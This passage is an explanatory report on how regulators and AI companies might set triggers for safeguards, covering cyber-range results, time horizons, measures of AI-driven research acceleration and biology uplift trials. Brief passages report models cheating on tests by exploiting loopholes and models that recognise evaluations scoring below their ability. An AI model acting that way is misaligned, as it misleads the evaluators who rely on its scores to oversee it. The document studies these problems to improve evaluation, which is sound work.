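Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It had named sophisticated cyber attacks as a possible danger in an earlier version of its policy, but said that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in the February 2026 version. In addition to the three range completions, AISI found that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could solve any tasks at that level before April 2025. Sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with the safeguards that OpenAI's High threshold required.

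Anterola and colleagues describe OpenAI's response to GPT-5.5 as a working commitment, in which a result clearly met a condition stated beforehand. "Clearly" is too strong, because two completions of an undefended network don't establish that a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Neither that part of OpenAI's condition nor the part about software flaws specifies a score, so staff still had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient.

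According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. But Anthropic chose this response voluntarily, and its policy would not have required the same for the next model. The trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose would have required stronger safeguards for both models, whichever of the conflicting counts is right.

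Epoch AI also cites sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence that high scores need not lead quickly to great harm. However, OpenAI released the model with the safeguards that its threshold had required, and these may have prevented harm.

### How quickly models outgrow tests

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half by 2025. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite of short hacking problems.

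AISI spent five months on "Zero Energy", a cyber range meant to last longer as a test than its earlier ones. It simulates a research company with separate networks for different functions, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on each machine. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, starting with the range's first use. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run.

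The results for OpenAI's other models show a bigger problem for anyone designing a trigger. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed. A regulator watching this score would have seen it go from zero to the maximum in one step. A buffer below the threshold, which Karnofsky recommends so that safeguards can begin early, doesn't help if scores jump over it. AISI would have needed partial scores, such as the number of machines a model had taken over, to anticipate Astra's success, and even those might not have risen in time.

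Zero Energy is more relevant than the earlier range because its defences resemble those of a careful company. But it had no security staff, cloud services or real users, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' standard protections for technical reasons. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

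### Time horizons

A percentage score stops rising once a model solves every task, so researchers have looked for a measure with no upper limit. METR, using software tasks, and AISI, using hacking tasks, both measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, run the model on the tasks, and calculate the length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50 or 80 percent. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

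The scale has no upper limit in principle, but AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Even with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. If a model never fails, testers cannot find the task length at which it begins to fail. AISI says that the horizons would be impossible to calculate without the token limit. The limit lowers the models' performance enough to measure and compare them, but it also makes the horizon a poor basis for a trigger about what an attacker who can pay for more tokens could do.

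The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It had few timings for the longest tasks, which determine the results for the best models.

How METR treats cheating also makes its time horizon estimates uncertain. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Either choice is defensible, because a model that exploits a loophole in the test hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may have shown a different and equally worrying skill. That choice alone would determine whether the model sets off a trigger at 40 hours, about one working week.

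### Faulty tests and models that recognise them

Flaws in a test can raise or lower a score. If the grader wrongly rejects correct answers on a quarter of the tasks, a perfect model would score 75 percent, and a trigger set at 80 percent could never fire. Leaked answers can inflate the score, because a model that has seen them in training can do well without the skill being tested.

Even careful testers make mistakes. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines at its edge. AISI disclosed the fault. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI also describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because better tools or a larger budget could improve them. But that applies to the network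 as tested, and the same models might have done worse if the router had been configured as AISI intended.

Anterola and colleagues note that developers' reports also describe models becoming more aware of when they are being tested, and that a model which recognises a test may perform below its ability. They suggest this might explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than its predecessor in one of Anthropic's biology trials, though the trials were small enough that the difference could be due to chance. A model cannot complete a full network intrusion without the necessary skills, so the problem mainly affects low scores, which a developer would use to show that its model is safe.

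### Tests closer to the feared act

For models that already pass the easier tests, Karnofsky sketches limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For cyber operations, he suggests recruiting specialists like those in a moderately well-funded state's hacking programme and giving them the model. They would attempt attacks as difficult as those of the leading intelligence services, against consenting organisations. They would take no sensitive data and would report how they got in, as professional security testers do.

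Human performance is no longer a useful ceiling for finding software flaws, because the feared model would be far better than people at this one skill. Karnofsky proposes giving vulnerability researchers early access to the model and measuring whether they find and exploit flaws much faster than before. To test persuasion, an expert would design a campaign around the model and try it on volunteers, some of whom would see conventional methods instead. Researchers could then compare the cost per person persuaded with existing estimates of what it costs to change a vote through television advertising or canvassing.

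He also cites as a precedent the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just received their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. The task tested fairly directly whether a country without experienced weapon designers could produce a workable design, which no physics exam would have shown.

Such tests are expensive mainly because they need people. Once the range exists, a run on Zero Energy costs at most a few hundred dollars, and AISI can repeat it overnight or over a few days. A trial with state-level hackers requires weeks of scarce specialists' time and partners willing to be attacked, so hardly anyone could afford to run it 72 times. The result would also be harder to repeat, because partners' defences differ and each partner will fix the weaknesses the first team finds.

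These costs make a limit eval unsuitable as a routine trigger for every new model or checkpoint. But Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI learned little from it about how much further the Astra models could go. If a developer waits until its models have solved every automated test before it starts recruiting specialists and partners, it will have to either decide on release without a result or hold the model back until the trial is over.

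## The pace of AI progress as a trigger for automated AI research

Evaluators can use a simulated network to test whether a model can carry out an intrusion, but they have no comparable test for the danger that AI systems will take over AI research. The research itself hurts nobody, but Anterola and colleagues describe how it could make other dangers worse: defences against one model may not work against the next, developers may understand new models less well, and people may lose control of them. Nobody can fill in the expected-harm formula, because there are no past cases from which to estimate attempts, success rates or damage.

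These routes to harm all involve speed. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every 20 weeks and developers need ten weeks to build safeguards for it. If research speeds up fivefold, a new generation arrives every four weeks, and two more will arrive before the first set of safeguards is ready. Companies therefore define their thresholds partly by acceleration. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

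### Three companies' wording

| Company and version | Acceleration required | Must AI be the cause? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | Yes | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Double the rate expected without much help from AI, and double the fastest extended rate observed without it | It must be plausible | Planned security and monitoring measures, and outside review of heavily redacted risk reports |
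| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Yes | A higher level of security |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the example of moving from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the same step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A superhuman research agent would also meet the condition. A lower threshold, which requires only stronger security, applies when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

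*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the Critical threshold comes too late and that OpenAI never defines "generational improvement" or "several months". It proposes a halt once METR's time horizon reaches two months, but existing tests contain too few long tasks to measure a horizon that long. Constantin reported that OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, so the wording may change.

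Anthropic has revised its condition several times. In its notes on the changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could have taken an earlier version to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. If better algorithms and more compute normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate would give two years' improvement in one year, or 81-fold.

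The July 2026 revision deals with a harder case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 16 points a year on some index. Slower growth in computing would have cut this to 8, but AI tools keep it at 16. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and the slowdown might continue to offset AI's contribution. Under the new wording, progress would have to reach 32 points a year to meet the threshold.

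That is easier to check, because the past rate is on record, while the rate without AI is a guess. But if the slowdown later ended, progress could speed up abruptly with no warning from the trigger. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also has a second condition, which applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

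### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring the rate of AI progress requires putting old and new models on one scale. No single test can do this for long, because models eventually score near its maximum. Epoch AI therefore publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks and estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs, much as chess ratings use common opponents to compare players who have never met.

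The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50 percent. If *a* is 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty scores 88 percent and one 40 points above scores 98 percent. These scores are close together, and a harder benchmark would separate the two models better. The index can therefore keep rising as long as some of its benchmarks are still hard for the best models, and Epoch can add new ones.

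The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so a model at 160 isn't "twice as capable" as one at 80. Rates of gain can still be compared, because dividing one by another cancels the units. Anterola and colleagues also argue that the index doesn't need to capture all real-world abilities if the ones it does capture speed up along with the rest. That assumption could fail for research, which depends on choosing good questions as well as on solving problems with known answers.

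### A trigger at five times the baseline

Anterola and colleagues propose a single rule that they think all three companies have implicitly accepted. Progress must be at least five times faster than a fixed baseline over at least three months:

ratio = (points gained ÷ days between releases × 365) ÷ baseline points per year

The calculation compares a developer's latest leading model with its previous one, or with an earlier one if those two are less than three months apart. The trigger fires when the ratio reaches 5.

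OpenAI's "several months" was taken to mean three because that makes its condition yield as much extra progress as Anthropic's. Anthropic's condition, a year at double speed, yields (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of extra progress. OpenAI's, three months at five times the speed, yields (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months. The comparison assumes that progress in 2024 ran at the average pace of 2018 to 2024.

The two triggers differ even though they imply the same amount of extra progress. A developer that ran at four times the baseline for a full year would gain 36 months of extra progress, three times what Anthropic's doubling implies, without ever reaching a ratio of 5. Even when the ratio-of-5 rule works as intended, a developer will have made 15 months' worth of ordinary progress in the three months before it triggers. That is late for a duty to halt, although Anterola and colleagues present the rule only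 as a minimum that companies could exceed.

The baseline has to stay fixed. If the rate doubled every year, from 16 points to 32, 64 and then 128, comparing each year with the previous one would always give a ratio of 2, while comparing the last year with the original 16 points would give a ratio of 8.

### The Mythos Preview calculation

Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 161 when the company announced it on 7 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days earlier, so Anterola and colleagues compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is 43.6 points a year. Their baseline is the rise from 122 for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet over 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below the threshold of 5. Mythos Preview would have had to gain just over 30 points to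 reach it.

The result depends on choices a regulator would have to make in advance. The last three rows below use invented changes to the inputs.

| Calculation | Recent gain per year | Baseline per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 43.6 | 16.4 | 2.66 |
| Compared with Opus 4.6, ignoring the three-month minimum | 53.9 | 16.4 | 3.29 |
| All four scores wrong by one point, in the directions that raise the ratio most | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.43 |
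| Mythos Preview ready 30 days before its announcement | 56.2 | 16.4 | 3.43 |
| Baseline half as fast | 43.6 | 8.2 | 5.33 |

The choice of baseline matters most. OpenAI's wording refers to 2024, while Anthropic's policy, until early 2026, used the period from 2018 to 2024. A longer period gives a more precise trend, but if progress had already sped up by 2024, it also lowers the baseline, which makes the trigger easier to set off. Mythos Preview would have set off the trigger with any baseline below 8.7 points a year. Anterola and colleagues recommend fitting a trend line to a company's scores, but in this example they draw the baseline through only two models.

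The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses different benchmarks from Epoch's, and the two aren't directly comparable. Anterola and colleagues read them from the company's published report on the model, so the scores are approximate. They cite research by Epoch's index team showing that the choice of benchmarks changes the index's slope little, but new benchmarks could still shift it. Better testing software or more computing per question could also raise new models' scores more than old ones'.

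Release dates are easy to find, but developers can easily change them. Suppose a model gains 31 points in 134 days, for a ratio of 5.2. If the developer delays the release by 30 days, the ratio falls to 4.2 and the trigger doesn't fire, even though the developer's researchers may have been using the model throughout. The date when the model became available inside the company would be a better measure, but companies don't always publish it.

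### Finding the cause of an acceleration

The index can rise for many reasons. A company might buy far more chips, hire a rival's best researchers or catch up by adopting published methods. Each could push the ratio above 5 without any AI system doing research. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have also accelerated, and whether the company's use of compute has jumped. These checks can make one explanation more likely, but they don't separate the effects of compute and automation, which often grow together.

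They also argue that the cause of faster progress may not matter, because any speed-up leaves less time to prepare for cyber attacks or biological weapons. This is a good reason to require more testing or faster work on defences. It is a weaker reason for a halt meant to prevent AI self-improvement, since extra chips give a one-time boost, while AI systems that are better at research could go on to build better ones.

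OpenAI's own figures show the difficulty. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, published internal measurements of how well its models predict text and proposed the measure, log-perplexity, as a basis for shared safety standards. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that a model gave to each token that came next, so a lower value means better prediction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

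The curve accelerated sharply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. That may be correct, but OpenAI's threshold requires a model to cause the improvement, so this explanation also affects whether the company would have to halt development.

Perplexity reflects gains in how efficiently compute is used, which a count of training operations leaves out. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers perplexity a better guide than compute alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from these gains. But perplexity measures the model before the later training that teaches it to reason or use tools.

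Average loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that developers use different training data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same piece of code equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If one divides the code into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.75, a gap as large as the one between GPT-4 and OpenAI's mathematical model. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but it would not correct for one company having trained on more code.

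Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit they won't cross until they can monitor models better. He expects new abilities to appear at values between 0.68 and 0.7 but says OpenAI doesn't know what those abilities will be. A limit in that range would control the pace of progress without being tied to any known danger.

### Measures of automation inside companies

Developers can observe automation more directly than outsiders can. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The index tracks automation, the suspected cause of faster AI progress, rather than the progress itself, so buying more chips would not by itself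 raise it.

The share of work led by AI still doesn't show how much faster research goes. Suppose the 26 percent refers to staff time and AI-led work takes no human time at all. The remaining 74 percent then limits the speed-up to 1/0.74, or 1.35 times. On the same assumptions, AI would have to lead half the work to double the pace and 80 percent to make it five times faster. Time spent supervising AI would reduce the gain, and using AI to run experiments that nobody previously had time for would increase it.

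The share of code that AI writes is easier to measure than the pace of AI progress, but it is a weaker sign of how much AI speeds up research. If AI writes 80 percent of a company's code and coding used to take a quarter of researchers' time, AI saves at most 20 percent of their total time, which speeds up their work by a factor of at most 1.25. The share also rises when AI writes code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

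Staff surveys can cover parts of the job that code counts miss, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. A survey would suit OpenAI's lower threshold, which compares a model's help with that of a human assistant. But employees have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and they may know which answer would create trouble for their employer. In February 2026, under an earlier wording of its research threshold, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the model's risk of sabotage so as not to rely on those assessments alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later leading model that was clearly more capable.

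In September, Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the rate of progress. This is compatible with the ratio of 2.66 for Mythos Preview, which covers only 134 days. If progress had returned to the baseline for the rest of a year, the year's total gain would have been 26.4 points, or 1.6 times the baseline. The finding also doesn't rule out an acceleration that has already begun, because Anthropic made the gains measured in Mythos Preview before its researchers had the finished model. Any speed-up the model caused could appear only in its successors.

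## Uplift trials

An uplift trial compares how well people with and without an AI model do a harmless task that resembles part of a dangerous one, such as making a weapon. This gives more direct evidence of whether models would help someone make a weapon than an index of AI progress, which can show that models are improving quickly but not what they would help people do. Researchers recruit people of a stated skill level and assign them to the two groups at random, because people who chose to use the model might already be more skilled or determined than the rest.

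An uplift trial's result is closer to risk than a test score because the trial has a comparison group. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. In one of them, growing human cells, 68.8 percent of those who had AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those who had only the internet. The harm that AI adds depends on how much it changes the chance of success, and the trial estimates that change for part of an attack. With a quiz score, someone still has to guess what people could do with the answers.

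### The 2025 laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. No participant had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, though half were studying or had studied biological sciences. In one group, 77 participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

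The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

The models may still have helped with smaller steps. The group with access to them was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

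Multiplying that figure across the stages of an attack would overstate the uplift. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give 2.9, but the estimated ratio for completing all three in the same analysis is only 1.32. This is probably because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the others, with or without AI.

### Why the result settles little

These numbers are compatible with both a worrying effect and no effect. Hong and colleagues estimate an 85.5 percent chance that AI helps with a typical task. If the ratio is log-normally distributed, which fits their figures well, the chance that AI at least doubles success is about 13 percent.

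The main outcome is even less informative, with a ratio of 0.79 and an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 (the matching upper limits are a coincidence). If two more people with AI had finished, their group's completion rate would have been 7.8 percent, higher than that of the group without AI.

The trial was too small because far fewer people finished than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, while specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. The internet group's actual rate was 6.6 percent, which left the trial with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to a rate of roughly 12 percent. The researchers wanted a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect. By the standard formula, that would take about 350 people in each group for a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

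The wording of a trigger therefore determines whether the same data require safeguards. If a rule requires safeguards only when a trial finds significant uplift, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds 64 percent of the time. If the rule requires safeguards unless a trial rules out a doubling, they would have stayed in place here, because the interval extends past 2. The second rule also gives developers a reason to pay for larger trials, while the first rewards small ones.

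The rule would also have to name one outcome in advance, because people could otherwise cite whichever result supported the decision they wanted. The main result would support not firing the trigger, but among participants who attended nearly every session, AI significantly raised success in growing cells, from 62.5 to 79.7 percent.

### Why novices gained so little

Computer-based tests suggest much greater uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and on three of the four sets with expert scores they beat experts who had only the internet. But the models alone often did better than novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, while the latest models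 alone scored between 55 and 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Hands-on skill explains part of the gap between results on the computer and in the laboratory. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. But the models also made mistakes, particularly in a task that required analysing DNA sequences. SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, later studied the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Novices were badly placed to notice these errors. If errors were a large part of the problem, more accurate models could raise uplift even if no one finds a better way to teach manual skills.

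The result also depends on how well people use the model. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. As people get more practice with AI, the same model may give them more uplift, so a low result in 2025 would not show that the model was still safe two years later.

### Trials of written plans

In most earlier trials, participants wrote plans instead of carrying them out. In a 2024 RAND study, they drafted plans for biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Anterola and colleagues report that the study found no significant difference in the plans' viability. The study scored each plan as a whole, so it could not show whether AI had helped with one stage and not another.

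Anthropic has run several trials of this kind. For Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Institute listed no human uplift trials for the other six companies it covered.

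In an apparently separate series of trials, experts wrote laboratory protocols with and without a model. Their scores were 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the threshold of 2 Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic lists the Opus 4.5 trial among the tests for its next safety level, so the threshold concerned a more serious danger than a model helping amateurs, as in Karnofsky's example. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

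Mythos Preview appears to have reversed that decline. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on the model, gives the average number of critical failures as 5.6 with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In another exercise, on catastrophic scenarios, no plan was judged both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. These exercises cover models released in 2026, but no laboratory trial of novices using such models seems to have appeared by that October.

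Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's ratios came from small samples and had no confidence intervals. Suppose each group had ten people, with average scores of 30 without the model and 59 with it, and a standard deviation of 20 within each group. The ratio would be 1.97, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.2 to 3.1. A trial like that could not distinguish 1.97 from 1.82, or show whether the true ratio was above 2.

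| Trial | What participants did | Result with AI compared with the internet alone | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Planned an attack on paper | No significant difference | not given |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Wrote a laboratory protocol | 1.82 times the score | not given |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Wrote a laboratory protocol | 1.97 times the score | not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | Did biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy | 2.63 to 6.87 |
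| Hong and colleagues, main outcome | Completed three laboratory tasks | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate | Attempted a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times the success rate | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The ratios measure different things, so their sizes are only loosely comparable. Still, the one trial that required people to do the physical work provides little support for the larger effects found in computer-based tasks.

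### How much uplift is too much

Company frameworks do not specify how large an effect should set off their triggers. OpenAI's phrase, "meaningful counterfactual assistance", is no more precise than Anthropic's "significantly help". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Two companies could get the same result from the same trial and disagree about whether the uplift was material.

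Anthropic's threshold of 2 is more definite, but a ratio depends heavily on how well the comparison group does. In the cell-growing task, 55.3 percent succeeded without AI, so even a model that made everyone succeed would produce a ratio of only 1.81, and a trigger set at 2 could never fire. When success is rare, a rise from 1 to 3 successes in 1,000 attempts triples the success rate but adds only two successes. A regulator would need to look at the difference in success rates as well as the ratio.

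The result also depends on which tools the comparison group may use. OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Hong and colleagues came close to that baseline by blocking AI, including AI summaries in search results. If they had given the comparison group the previous year's models, they would have measured only the latest year's gain. It is also becoming harder to keep a comparison group from using AI. Four people in the internet group admitted using it occasionally, although excluding them did not change the conclusions.

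Danger may not rise in proportion to the uplift measured in a trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the relationship follows a power law, twofold uplift would correspond to an increase of about 35 percent. That may be enough to justify a heavy duty when the event could kill millions of people, but the estimate rests on forecasters' judgment rather than measurement.

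### Stand-in tasks

A safe task can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Success in the trial was easier in some ways than in a real attack, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain everything, combine the steps and avoid attention.

In other ways the trial was harder than a real attempt would be. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all, and could not study between them, whereas the amateur in Karnofsky's example has six months. An attacker could also use software that other people had built around the model, which might take months to appear. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that researchers do not yet know whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects.

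The trial also covered only novices. Experts may need less help to become dangerous, and companies' highest thresholds concern expert teams making new kinds of weapon. A trial to test that danger would have to recruit scarce specialists and define success in research that nobody has done before. If it came too close to the real work, it could create dangerous knowledge.

### Months of work between releases

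Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but the trial's laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and four people had spent more than a year on the project. Four leading models came out while participants were still working. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, so the help available to the AI group changed partway through. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

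Anthropic says it is in a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, and the laboratory studies that might show this finish after more powerful models are available.

Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of every model. The trials would show how far the quick tests can be trusted. Most of the costs are fixed, so researchers could study several models at once, or keep recruiting new participants as models appear. Even so, if a trial started every six months, lasted two months and needed another month for analysis, a dangerous model released just after recruitment closed would have no trial results for nine months. If new models kept coming 61 days apart, as Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview did,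 four more could be released in that time.

Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. A company can strengthen its filters when the trial ends if the model runs on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights. He also thinks companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because recent filters for dangerous biology probably took months to build. Companies could then use a trial to help decide when to switch on or relax existing safeguards.

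Despite the long preparation, the trial cost only $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Righetti considers skilled staff scarcer than money. He suggests that companies pool their funding or that government institutes run the trials. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab could host them. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million from the government, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million.

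Some results would stay private even with more money, because a full list of where a model helped and where it failed could guide an attacker. Hong and colleagues' advisory board weighed the dangers of publication before approving their paper. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on that board, though neither had authority over the study. Anthropic likewise says it may redact its risk reports for public safety, among other reasons. A trigger could still require a company to publish the trial's design, the number of participants and the interval around the result, since none of these would help anyone make a weapon.

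### No common biological indicator

Anterola and colleagues looked for a biological measure that could serve as a common trigger, as the 32-step network range does in their cyber proposal. They found none that still distinguishes between the best models, that several organisations have validated, and that covers the whole route from an idea to an attack. The companies' wording was not the main obstacle, since the three thresholds in the comparison all describe serious help to people with limited expertise.

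Each candidate measure falls short. Models have reached the top scores on a set of long written questions about biological threats. The virology test covers only part of the route to a biological threat, and models already outscore experts on it. A newer test of designing biological sequences may give early warning of the most advanced threats, but only Anthropic has used it. Anthropic's uplift trials are closest to the actual risk but are not standardised.

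The existing tests also concentrate on stages where an attacker mainly needs information. Even large gains there may add little danger while hands-on stages remain the bottleneck. Anterola and colleagues found no measure specific to delivery, the stage where an attacker spreads the agent. They warn that automated laboratories and biological design tools could weaken the practical barriers, so a finding that those barriers still hold needs regular rechecking.

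Instead of a working trigger, they describe one that would apply Murray and colleagues' method of expert estimates and simulation to the difficult practical stages. It would fire if the overall chance of success rose by more than a set amount, such as doubling, in at least one in ten simulated cases (the 90th percentile). A group led by FAR.AI, a research organisation, is developing methods for making such estimates.

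Under that rule, uncertainty alone could set off the trigger, because wider ranges in the specialists' estimates raise the 90th percentile. For example, the laboratory trial, which measured typical tasks and not the whole attack, had a pooled estimate of 1.42. Assuming the same distribution as before, its 90th percentile is about 2.1, just over the threshold. But Anterola and colleagues also ask for statistically significant uplift at the practical stages, and the interval around 1.42 includes 1 (no effect). The same evidence would pass one part of the proposed test and fail the other, so a regulator would have to decide which part takes priority before using the test.

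## Holistic expert judgment

When test results leave it unclear how dangerous a model is, as the laboratory trial of novices did, someone has to weigh the evidence and decide. AI companies do this through committees that review everything the company knows about a model and through written arguments that the model is safe enough. Researchers have also tried structured expert elicitation, in which specialists estimate probabilities under set rules.

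| Procedure | Who decides | On what record | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
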